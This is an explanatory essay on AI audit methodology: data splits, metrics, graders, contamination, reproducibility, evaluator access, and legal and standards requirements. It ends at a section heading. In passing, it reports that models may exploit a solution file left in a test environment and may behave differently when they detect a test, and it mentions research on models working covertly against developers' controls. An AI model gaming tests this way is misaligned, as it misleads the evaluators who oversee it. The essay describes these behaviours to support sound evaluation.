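# Benchmarks and Datasets in AI Audits: Managing Training and Test Data and Making Evaluations Reproducible

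## What an AI audit measures and what makes a result repeatable

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that developed it, against stated criteria, and the auditor must justify the conclusion with evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes AI auditing as a young field that still lacks the standard metrics and procedures long established in finance and health care auditing.

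An audit may include reading documents and questioning staff, but its numbers usually come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items (questions, cases or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers. The auditor gives the items to the system, scores its answers and reports a figure such as "3% harmful answers". That figure depends on many of the auditor's choices as well as on the system, so two competent auditors can report different figures for the same system.

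### A hiring classifier

Suppose a firm sells a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, which marks each job application "invite" or "reject". An auditor wants to know whether it turns away qualified women more often than qualified men. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.)

The developer, meaning the organisation whose system the auditor examines, will normally have divided its old applications into three sets. It used the training set to train the classifier and the tuning set to adjust settings, such as the cut-off score above which an applicant gets an invitation. The test set is used only to calculate the reported score. If it included applications already used for training or tuning, the reported score would overstate how well the classifier works on new ones. The classifier might have memorised an application from training, and a cut-off that the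 developer picked because it worked well on certain applicants will work well on them again.

Auditors can correctly calculate different results from the same predictions if they use different metrics. For example, a test set holds 500 men and 500 women, and experienced recruiters have judged 200 of each to be qualified. The classifier rejects 30 of the qualified men (15%) and 50 of the qualified women (25%). It also invites 30 of the 300 unqualified men and 30 of the 300 unqualified women (10% each). An auditor who compares wrongful rejections reports a gap of ten percentage points, while one who compares wrongful invitations reports no gap. An auditor who ignores qualifications and divides the women's invitation rate (180 of 500, or 36%) by the men's (200 of 500, or 40%) reports a ratio of 0.9.

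A harder problem is that the recruiters' labels determine who counts as "qualified" in the test. If the recruiters undervalued women, a classifier that agrees with them perfectly will show no wrongful rejections, even when it rejects qualified women. The test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is said to measure, therefore depends far more on the labels than on the classifier.

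### A language model and harmful requests

The second auditor wants to know how often a language model gives dangerous help. She writes 400 requests for things like a poison recipe or a way to track a former partner's phone. She runs them one by one through a harness, the software that sends items to a model and collects and scores the answers. This kind of test has no answer key, so she also needs a grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, to decide whether each answer is harmful.

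The number of attempts per request can greatly change the result. If every request had a 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each attempt, one attempt per request would give a failure rate of about 2%. With ten independent attempts, and a rule that counts a request as failed if any attempt fails, the expected rate is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and a newspaper could print either figure as the model's "failure rate". The increase is smaller if a few requests account for most of the failures.

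Graders also make errors. If the model gives harmful answers to 8 of the 400 requests, and the grader misses one harmful answer in five and wrongly flags one harmless answer in twenty, it will on average flag 6.4 of the 8 harmful answers and 19.6 of the 392 harmless ones. The auditor then reports 26 failures, or 6.5%, when the true rate is 2%, and three quarters of the reported failures are false alarms. A grader that is itself a language model may also favour answers that resemble its own. For this reason, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against using a grader from the same family as the model under test.

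Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A model that learned to refuse these 400 requests word for word may still answer a paraphrase. Contamination can be accidental, and a developer can get much of the same effect without it. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, points out that developers often target well-known evaluations by training on similar material, much as schools teach to the test. Manheim thinks the scores still have some meaning after that, but that comparing models becomes very difficult.

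Construct validity is also a concern here, because a count of bad answers to typed requests reveals little about a system that browses, writes files and runs programs for hours on its own. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) concluded from a workshop that many existing evaluation practices are poorly suited to such systems.

### Three kinds of agreement

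People who ask whether a result "holds up" may mean any of three things. Repeatability is agreement when the same auditor runs the same test again. Reproducibility is agreement when a different auditor follows the same written procedure. Replication is agreement when somebody tests the same question with newly collected data. (Usage differs between fields, and some authors swap the last two words.)

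The hiring classifier's results are probably repeatable without any effort, since most classifiers give the same output for the same application every time. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the harmful-answer test might find 8 failures on Monday and 11 on Tuesday with nothing changed. A second auditor needs to know that spread first. Finding 10 failures would need no explanation, but finding 40 would mean that something in her procedure or in the model differs from the first auditor's.

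A regulator needs, at a minimum, a reproducible result. Suppose it orders the hiring firm to withdraw its classifier because of the ten-point gap. The firm will hire its own expert, and the order will be hard to defend if that expert follows the written procedure and finds a gap of four points.

An employer thinking of buying the classifier needs replication, preferably on applicants like its own. It will use the classifier on next spring's applicants, who may come from other schools and apply for other jobs, so it gains little from a repeat analysis that finds the same gap in last year's thousand applications.

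An audit result can be repeatable, reproducible and even replicable, and still be wrong. Contamination doesn't reduce repeatability or reproducibility, because a model that has memorised the test will pass it for every auditor who runs it. Only new items will reveal the problem. Bad labels can go undetected even in a replication, because if the same recruiters judge a thousand new applicants with the same prejudice, the new audit will confirm the old result.

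### What two auditors must hold fixed

The evaluation protocol is the full set of choices about how a test is run: items, prompts, model settings, tools, number of attempts and scoring. The grader and the scoring rule are part of the protocol, but they have their own rows below because an auditor can change the result by changing either one, without collecting new answers from the system.

| To fix | Hiring classifier | Language model |
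|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release, and the cut-off for an invitation | The exact version, and any further training since |
| Dataset version (one frozen state of a dataset, with an identifier and a list of changes) | Which 1,000 applications, with which labels | Which 400 requests, word for word |
| Rest of the protocol | What to do with incomplete applications | Prompt format, randomness setting, tools, number of attempts |
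| Grader | A program that compares each decision with the recruiters' labels | Which model or which people, with what instructions |
| Scoring rule | Wrongful rejections, wrongful invitations or invitation rates | Share of harmful answers, or share of requests with at least one |

Carro and colleagues would add easily forgotten entries such as how the auditor reaches the model (a bare programming interface or the consumer product), how much text or computing the model may use, and, where it applies, the hardware. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats prompt format and settings as part of what a test measures. On that view, a score always describes a model in a particular set-up.

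Published scores show how far practice falls short of this. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks from real projects that the large developers all quoted for a time. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI reported results on a subset of 477 tasks starting with o3-mini, and averaged four trials for that model. Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3, gave the model a command line and two other tools, and seems to have used all 500 tasks.

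Leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks can reverse the order of two models with close scores, even if the trials and tools are the same. A model that solves 350 of the 500 tasks scores 70%. On the remaining 477, the same answers would score 73.4% if the model had failed all the dropped tasks, and 68.6% if it had solved them all. Readers can at least correct for this when the developer states which subset was used. This is a reason to keep an evaluation record, a file in which the auditor records the data, code, settings and results of a test.

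### Who audits, and what they may publish

Developers audit themselves, but Verma and colleagues note that developers rarely share the results and that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent. External auditors now come from government, non-profit organisations and commercial firms. Much of their work on the most capable models depends on voluntary agreements, although News From The States reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory.

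Government institutes test models before release. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this testing. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the center in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had them, as Claims Journal reported in *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models, and a joint test by Korea and Singapore of whether AI agents leak data.

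On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes noted in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

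That right had a visible effect within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether any finding depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

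OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw reasoning and a selection of OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

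Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any result on an internal-only model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full text, so it would learn of a fault that appeared only in such a model, but the public would not. Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

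Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers' controls, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. By early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not reach a definitive finding.

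Commercial auditors raise the question of who pays. Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture to test its models and safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also conceded there that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for its own evaluation while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

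That same week in September, more than a hundred researchers and practitioners had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's proposed terms, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these terms, evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company they examine. The last condition is demanding for a large consultancy whose business is helping clients deploy AI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also calls for continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

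All these negotiations concern access, but access alone does not establish a result. Brookings made this argument in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) and asked how to ensure useful results now that key companies have promised to let evaluators in. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, also said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

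The November assessment at Anthropic supports them. METR had unusually deep access and was candid about the redactions. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which an outside reader cannot weigh without seeing the evidence. A second auditor with no special access could rerun the harmful-answer test from a published protocol and the 400 requests, as long as the same model version was still available. But if the requests are published, they could end up in the next model's training data.

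## What laws and formal standards require of training and test data

Most laws on AI data require the data to meet a quality goal, such as being "representative", or require developers to document the data they used. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, relies on both. Only a few narrow rules prescribe a procedure that a second auditor could repeat.

### Quality goals in the EU's AI Act

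The Act's main data rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education and law enforcement. These rules would apply to the hiring classifier from the previous section. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines the same training, tuning and test sets as before, but calls the tuning data "validation data".

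The European Commission's *Article 10* (consolidated text of 27 July 2026) requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used and take account of the place and setting of its use. The developer also needs data governance practices that cover, among other things, the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, likely biases and known gaps. Article 10 sets no sample size, maximum error rate or test of representativeness. If a system involves no training, the requirements apply only to its test data.

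The European Union extended the goals to labels in recital 67, which covers the recruiters' verdicts on who was qualified, although a prejudiced verdict may still count as error-free. Article 10 comes closest to addressing construct validity where it requires the developer to state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. If the hiring firm wrote down "we assume that recruiters' verdicts measure ability", an auditor would at least have a statement to challenge.

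Article 10 also lets developers meet the goals with a combination of datasets. A developer might argue that a test set with few applicants over 55 is acceptable because the training set has plenty. The wording doesn't clearly rule this out, but such a test set would be of little use to an auditor, who can measure error rates only for the people in it.

Bias tests often need data on ethnicity, religion or health, which EU privacy law protects as "special categories". In 2026 the EU moved the permission to use such data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the permission now covers all AI systems and models, where the use is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and that the old safeguards remain. One of these, listed in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025),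 requires the data to be deleted once the developer has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. After that, a second auditor can't rerun the test on the same records. The first auditor's totals for each group may survive, but nobody can check them against individual cases.

Article 10 doesn't bind anyone yet. The hiring firm originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Act's own list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates.

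### Records, and who may see them

Developers will have to support their claims with technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. For training data, it requires datasheets that describe where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them. For tests, the developer must describe its procedures, its metrics and the main characteristics of the test data. It must also include test logs and reports signed and dated by the people responsible.

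A signed log shows who is responsible for a test, which will matter if the firm and a regulator end up in court, but it doesn't contain enough information to repeat the test. Annex IV requires the system's version and the versions of relevant software, but a description of the data's "main characteristics" doesn't identify which 1,000 applications the developer used. The firm could replace 50 of them and the description would still be accurate. Annex IV mentions neither a dataset version nor a content hash, which is a short code, computed from a file, that changes if any part of the file changes.

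For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring, no outsider has to check this file before the product goes on sale. The developer examines its own documentation under Annex VI, although the authorities can demand the datasets later. Some other systems need approval from a "notified body", an outside assessor that a national authority has designated, and the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out that assessor's powers:

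- It gets full access to the training, tuning and test sets, remotely if appropriate, as far as its task requires.
- If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- It gets the model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have failed.
- If it refuses a certificate because of the training data, the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

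The voluntary agreements with frontier developers start with access to models rather than data. One large advantage of access to data is that an auditor can check for contamination directly by searching the training set for test items. But a notified body that wants to run its own tests also needs its own data. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members will sometimes need independent, well-documented datasets for additional testing. Annex VII does not specify where they would get these datasets.

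Developers have to disclose far less to the public. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. In the template, most developers list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by volume of content. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data include copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The law counts testing and validation as part of training, so developers arguably have to describe their test sets too.

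Both duties require documentation but set no quality goal. An auditor might learn from a summary that a developer scraped a website that hosts a benchmark, but not whether the scraped pages included her 400 harmful requests or whether the developer filtered them out before training.

### The code for general-purpose models

The AI Act places separate obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. Signing the code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose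 models since 2 August 2026.

Signatories promise that their full model evaluations will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as possible within the test setting, and external validity means it is a usable guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Reproducibility means much the same as in the previous section. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed these qualities, among others, when no standards existed for evaluations of general-purpose models.

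The glossary suggests how a developer might demonstrate each quality. For internal validity, the suggestions include using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, and keeping test data out of training. It mentions canary strings, unique character sequences that test authors put in their files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training. For reproducibility, an independent party could repeat the evaluation, or the developer could securely give the EU's AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation.

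All of these are examples of what a developer "may" show, so the chapter sets quality goals but leaves the procedures optional. It doesn't specify how large a sample must be to count as "large enough". RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles more detailed but still preliminary practices for each stage from design to documentation. Safety benchmarks for the risks in the Code are also still in development, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

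The Code sets firmer requirements for what evaluators receive. Evaluation teams must get relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate to the risk and the method. They must also get enough computing power for re-runs. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after release, though the model may no longer be available by then.

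One clause addresses leaks by forbidding developers to store or analyse what external evaluators send to the model, or what the model answers, without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, when an auditor runs secret test requests through a developer's own interface, the developer could keep them and train its next model on them. However, an evaluator would find it very hard to verify that the developer has kept no copy. Developers can also skip external evaluation altogether if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator.

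### Rules that fix a procedure

China's standard for public generative AI services contains far more numbers than any of the European texts. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The agency classes it as recommended, but it supports the official registration of services that can shape public opinion.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
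|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data for each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90% acceptable |
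| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

The 5% limit and the 90% pass mark are requirements in the main text. The sample sizes and the other pass marks come from an appendix labelled "for reference". The standard lists 31 types of risk, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and incitement to overthrow the socialist system, so its criteria for clean data are partly political.

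Two assessors who follow these instructions will ask the same number of questions and require the same score, but they may still disagree on whether the service passes. The appendix fixes the size of the question bank and the number of questions for each risk, but not the questions themselves, and whoever builds the bank also writes the criteria for a bad answer. An assessor with easier questions will record more acceptable answers. The result also depends on chance, since a service that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would reach 900 out of 1,000 in about one in six random samples of questions.

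The appendix also calls for the banks to be updated at least once a month. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare for particular questions, but a second assessor can't repeat a March test in June unless someone has kept the March version.

A clause on model training creates a more serious problem. It suggests that developers build a bank of risk questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again, but it does not require new questions for the second test. If a developer reuses the old questions, the model will have been tuned on the questions used to test it, and the new score will be too high.

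New York City specifies the calculation and the source of the data for bias audits of hiring tools, but sets no passing score. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city's 2023 rules require the auditor to divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. For the invented hiring classifier, this calculation gives the ratio of 0.9 but does not measure the ten-point gap in wrongful rejections.

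The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from employers' actual use of the tool. Several employers can pool their records, but an employer may rely on other employers' data only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. The auditor may use other data, which the rules call "test data", only if there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit. The published summary must then explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and how the test data were generated and obtained.

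This preference for real records is reasonable, since a vendor could easily assemble artificial applicants on whom its tool looks fair. But the rules don't define "statistically significant", so the auditor decides when historical data are insufficient. Auditors with different standards could test the same tool on entirely different data and both comply.

The US Food and Drug Administration has dealt with a problem that Article 10 does not address, which is how often a developer may use the same test set. Each time a developer sees a score and adjusts its product, the test set becomes a little more like a tuning set. The agency's guidance on computer-assisted detection devices, first issued in 2012, covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. It allows reuse if the developer can show that this doesn't unreasonably bias the performance estimate, and it recommends several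 controls:

- The developer draws test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- It retires cases from outdated equipment or imaging methods.
- It sets a small, fixed limit on how many times a case can serve in a test.
- A firewall separates the assessment team from the people who build the algorithm, who see only summary results.
- A log records who used the data, under what conditions and with what result.

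The guidance isn't binding, and it leaves the size of the "small, fixed limit" to the developer. It is still the most practical of these texts for keeping test data separate from development, and little in it is specific to medical images. For example, the auditor with 400 harmful requests could write 4,000, draw 400 at random for each test, and retire each request after two or three uses.

### Who decides what is "sufficiently representative"

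One objection to Article 10 is that its wording leaves each auditor to choose a threshold. Suppose 8% of the hiring firm's real applicants are over 55, but only 4% of the people in its test set are (40 of 1,000). One auditor rejects the test set because its share of older applicants is only half the real one.

A second auditor cares more about whether the group is large enough to measure. If 16 of the 40 are qualified, a single wrongful rejection changes the group's wrongful rejection rate by about six percentage points. She asks for 200 qualified older applicants, which would far exceed the group's real share. A third auditor accepts the set as it is, because Article 10, which all three can cite, requires only "sufficient" representation.

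Under Annex IV, a developer that has not applied an official European standard must describe its own solutions for meeting the requirements. In practice, the developer chooses a threshold first, and the auditor then has to decide whether to accept it.

International standards also mostly leave the choice to the developer. The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with data quality for machine learning. Its first part, adopted in draft as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2024), covers concepts and terminology. The second, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024), provides quality measures and guidance on reporting them, which an auditor could use directly. The third, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024), sets requirements for managing data quality but explicitly does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics. The fourth, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024), describes common ways to organise data quality work, including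 labelling.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is more general. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation defines its own data quality requirements and documents the origin and preparation of its data, and a certification body checks that the system meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for those certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors. A certificate shows that the hiring firm has a process for choosing data. It does not give the classifier's error rate, and two certified firms may define representative data very differently.

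Standard-setters reply to this objection that a European standard will supply the missing method. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are working on prEN 18284, *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. According to its abstract, the standard will provide metrics and a methodology for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of training, tuning and test data. Davenport, who leads the working group on it, outlined a June 2025 draft that covers datasets from planning to retirement. One chapter deals with the "semantic independence" of test data. The phrase suggests that a paraphrase of a training item would not count as a proper test item, which would be a much clearer rule than anything in the Act.

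The work has been slow. The project started on 5 September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, its entry on the website of DIN, the German standards institute. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. Luxembourg's government portal, Portail Qualité, lists 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 in development. The published ones include EN 18286:2026, a quality management standard for the AI Act. On data, the committee has published CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report that describes how existing standards and regulations relate to each other.

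Even a finished standard may answer only half of the objection. With a shared metric, the three auditors would report the same figure for the 40 older applicants and could see that they disagree about the threshold, not the data. But according to the abstract, the standard will provide metrics, with no mention of pass marks. A sensible reason to omit them is that Article 10 ties quality to the intended purpose, and a test set large enough for sorting job applications may be far too small for detecting tumours.

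Davenport's group was not standardising the rules on special categories of data, partly because it did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary", and he asked for help with measures of bias. For now the objection stands. An auditor who has to judge whether data are "sufficiently representative" would do well to write down her threshold, and her reasons for it, before she opens the data. The Chinese standard suggests that an official number would not fully solve the problem, because two assessors can apply the same 90% pass mark to different questions.

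## Published procedures for choosing, splitting, versioning and recording a test

Two documents from 2026 give auditors a procedure for choosing a benchmark, running it and recording what they did. Both are voluntary and cover automated benchmarks, in which a program or model grades the answers.

The earlier one comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency invited comments on the draft, numbered AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The draft covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks, the running of the test, and the analysis and reporting of results. NIST does not appear to have published a final text. Its newest draft in this area, which it announced on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating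 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns a different kind of study, which measures how much a system helps people with a task. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence".)

The later document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It is the Network's first guidance on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network built on the NIST draft and wrote for outside evaluators who use other people's benchmarks. It excluded tests of AI agents and tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the guidance doesn't cover the auditor with the 400 harmful requests, although most of the steps would work for her too.

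### From an objective to a benchmark

An auditor starts by writing down why she is testing and what she wants to measure. The Network asks for a working definition of the property, a statement of what it leaves out, and a reason to think the chosen tasks measure the property. The definition limits what she can claim later. If she defines the property as "answers graduate-level science questions correctly", she can't report that the model reasons like a scientist.

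The purpose also determines the metric. In the Network's example of a hiring application, one employer mainly wants to avoid missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out unqualified ones. An auditor testing the invented hiring classifier would find a gap between women and men under the first aim but not the second.

Civil rights groups think an audit is most likely to go wrong at this stage. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) applied the NIST draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers, and 17 other organisations co-signed NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They argued that a well-run evaluation can still miss discrimination if its designers did not set out to look for it. For high-stakes uses, they asked NIST to include two kinds of discrimination in the objectives: disparate treatment, where a system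 gives different outputs for otherwise identical inputs from different groups, and disparate impact, where outcomes differ between groups. They also want evaluators to report results for each protected group and to record whether a benchmark can detect such differences.

The request is sensible, since an average score can't reveal a gap between groups. But NFHA itself says that current benchmarks were not designed to detect the kinds of discrimination that AI can produce in regulated fields such as housing, so the answer in most of these records would at first be "no".

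With an objective in hand, the auditor surveys the available benchmarks. The Network suggests that she read some items herself and document several points about each candidate:

- whether it measures the property directly, measures something related, or predicts a real outcome
- whether its difficulty suits the purpose, since a "saturated" benchmark, on which all strong models score near the top, can't separate them
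- how many items it has and how varied they are
- how likely it is that models have trained on it
- what it costs to run, and whether others have published scores or human baselines for it

These criteria can conflict. Published scores help an auditor check that her set-up works, but developers have had ample opportunity to train on a benchmark with many published scores.

An evaluator should decide separately whether automatic grading suits the question. The Network warns that automating can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, and advises them to compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reported similar advice in the NIST draft, which is that automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well for subjective or changing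 ones.

### Splitting the items

Few auditors report results from the first prompt they write. They try different wordings and settings to find out what the model can do, a process called capability elicitation. If an auditor tries ten prompts and reports the best score on the same items, the score will be too high, because the winning prompt was partly lucky on those items. The Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the benchmark into three separate parts:

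| Part | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | A few items, such as 2 to 5 | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
| Tuning set | 70–80% of items | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation set | 20–30% of items | The reported score, after all tuning has ended |

The tuning set here is the auditor's own, separate from the developer's. The auditor must not look at the evaluation set while she tunes, and she should record how she divided the items between the two sets. If the benchmark contains several variants of one question, she should keep them in the same set. Otherwise she will tune her prompt on near copies of the items she later scores.

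In a footnote, the Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. The absolute number of items for exploration and tuning is usually what matters, so a very large benchmark doesn't need 70–80% of its items for tuning.

For an audit, the footnote is better advice than the percentages. With 500 items, the default might use 5 for exploration, 370 for choosing a prompt and only 125 for the reported score. A score from 125 items is much less precise than one from 500. An auditor comparing three prompts could probably manage with 100 tuning items, and one who accepts the benchmark's standard prompt needs none.

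The exploratory set is also too small for one of the Network's intended uses, which is to check that evaluators' results roughly match the developer's published scores, in case their copy of the model is faulty. A model with a true score of 80% will answer all five items correctly about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and five right answers are also the most likely result for a model with a true score of 95%. This check needs perhaps a hundred items, which should come from the tuning set.

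None of this protects against contamination. The split stops the auditor from fitting her prompts to the scored items, but if the benchmark is public, the developer may have trained on all three parts.

### Running the test and keeping the logs

The Network advises evaluators to start with small runs on a few items to check that the software works and saves its logs. They should then alternate between small and larger runs until they trust the set-up, and only then run the whole test. This way, a mistake caught early spoils only a few answers instead of thousands. These trial runs should use tuning items, so that the scored items stay unseen.

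Evaluators should read a model's answers as well as its scores. In its housing test, NFHA found made-up content and prompt template failures that automatic scoring had missed. The Network lists other faults that an average score can hide, such as subtle refusals, answers in the wrong format, and models that find a solution file left in the test environment. A model may also behave differently if it detects signs of a test. Evaluators should report any outputs that mention such signs, although a model may detect them without mentioning them.

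After the final run, the auditor keeps the full logs: everything that went into the model, everything that came out, and the grader's own inputs and verdicts if the grader is a model. She labels each log as a debugging, tuning or final run. The Network also wants the record to include:

- the exact model version
- the provider, because two companies can serve the same model with different limits on text length, or in a compressed form that performs worse
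- the code commit, an identifier for the exact state of the test software
- the prompts, the scoring rules and settings such as randomness and reasoning effort
- whether the developer's safeguards were on or off

Answers can vary between runs even with randomness set to zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests from different customers. Smith notes that the NIST draft treats internet access as an especially important setting, since a model with a browser may look up the answers.

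The Network concedes that small evaluators can't do everything, but doesn't say what they should do first. The logs and version details seem a good place to start, because an auditor can improve her analysis later but can't recover a model version she never recorded.

A model used as a grader can also become unavailable. NFHA found that its test would stop working if the provider withdrew the grader model, and it asked for a documented replacement plan. With full logs, a new grader can regrade the old answers. But an auditor needs to know how often the two graders disagree, so both should grade the same few hundred answers while the old one is still available.

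The Network asks evaluators to report results with a measure of uncertainty, such as standard errors or confidence intervals, but its document does not cover how to interpret them. The NIST draft has a part on analysis and reporting. According to Smith, it also calls for a measure of uncertainty and advises evaluators to avoid claims beyond the benchmark's scope. It suggests that they consider publishing results for each item and lists releasing transcripts (the full text of the model's runs) as an emerging practice.

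In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers argued that transcripts are essential for judging the safety of AI agents. They searched transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, for broken rules. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, which the final scores would not have shown. Published transcripts usually contain the test questions, so an auditor who wants to reuse a secret test could show the transcripts to a regulator or a second auditor and publish only the item-level results.

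### Versions, hashes and corrected items

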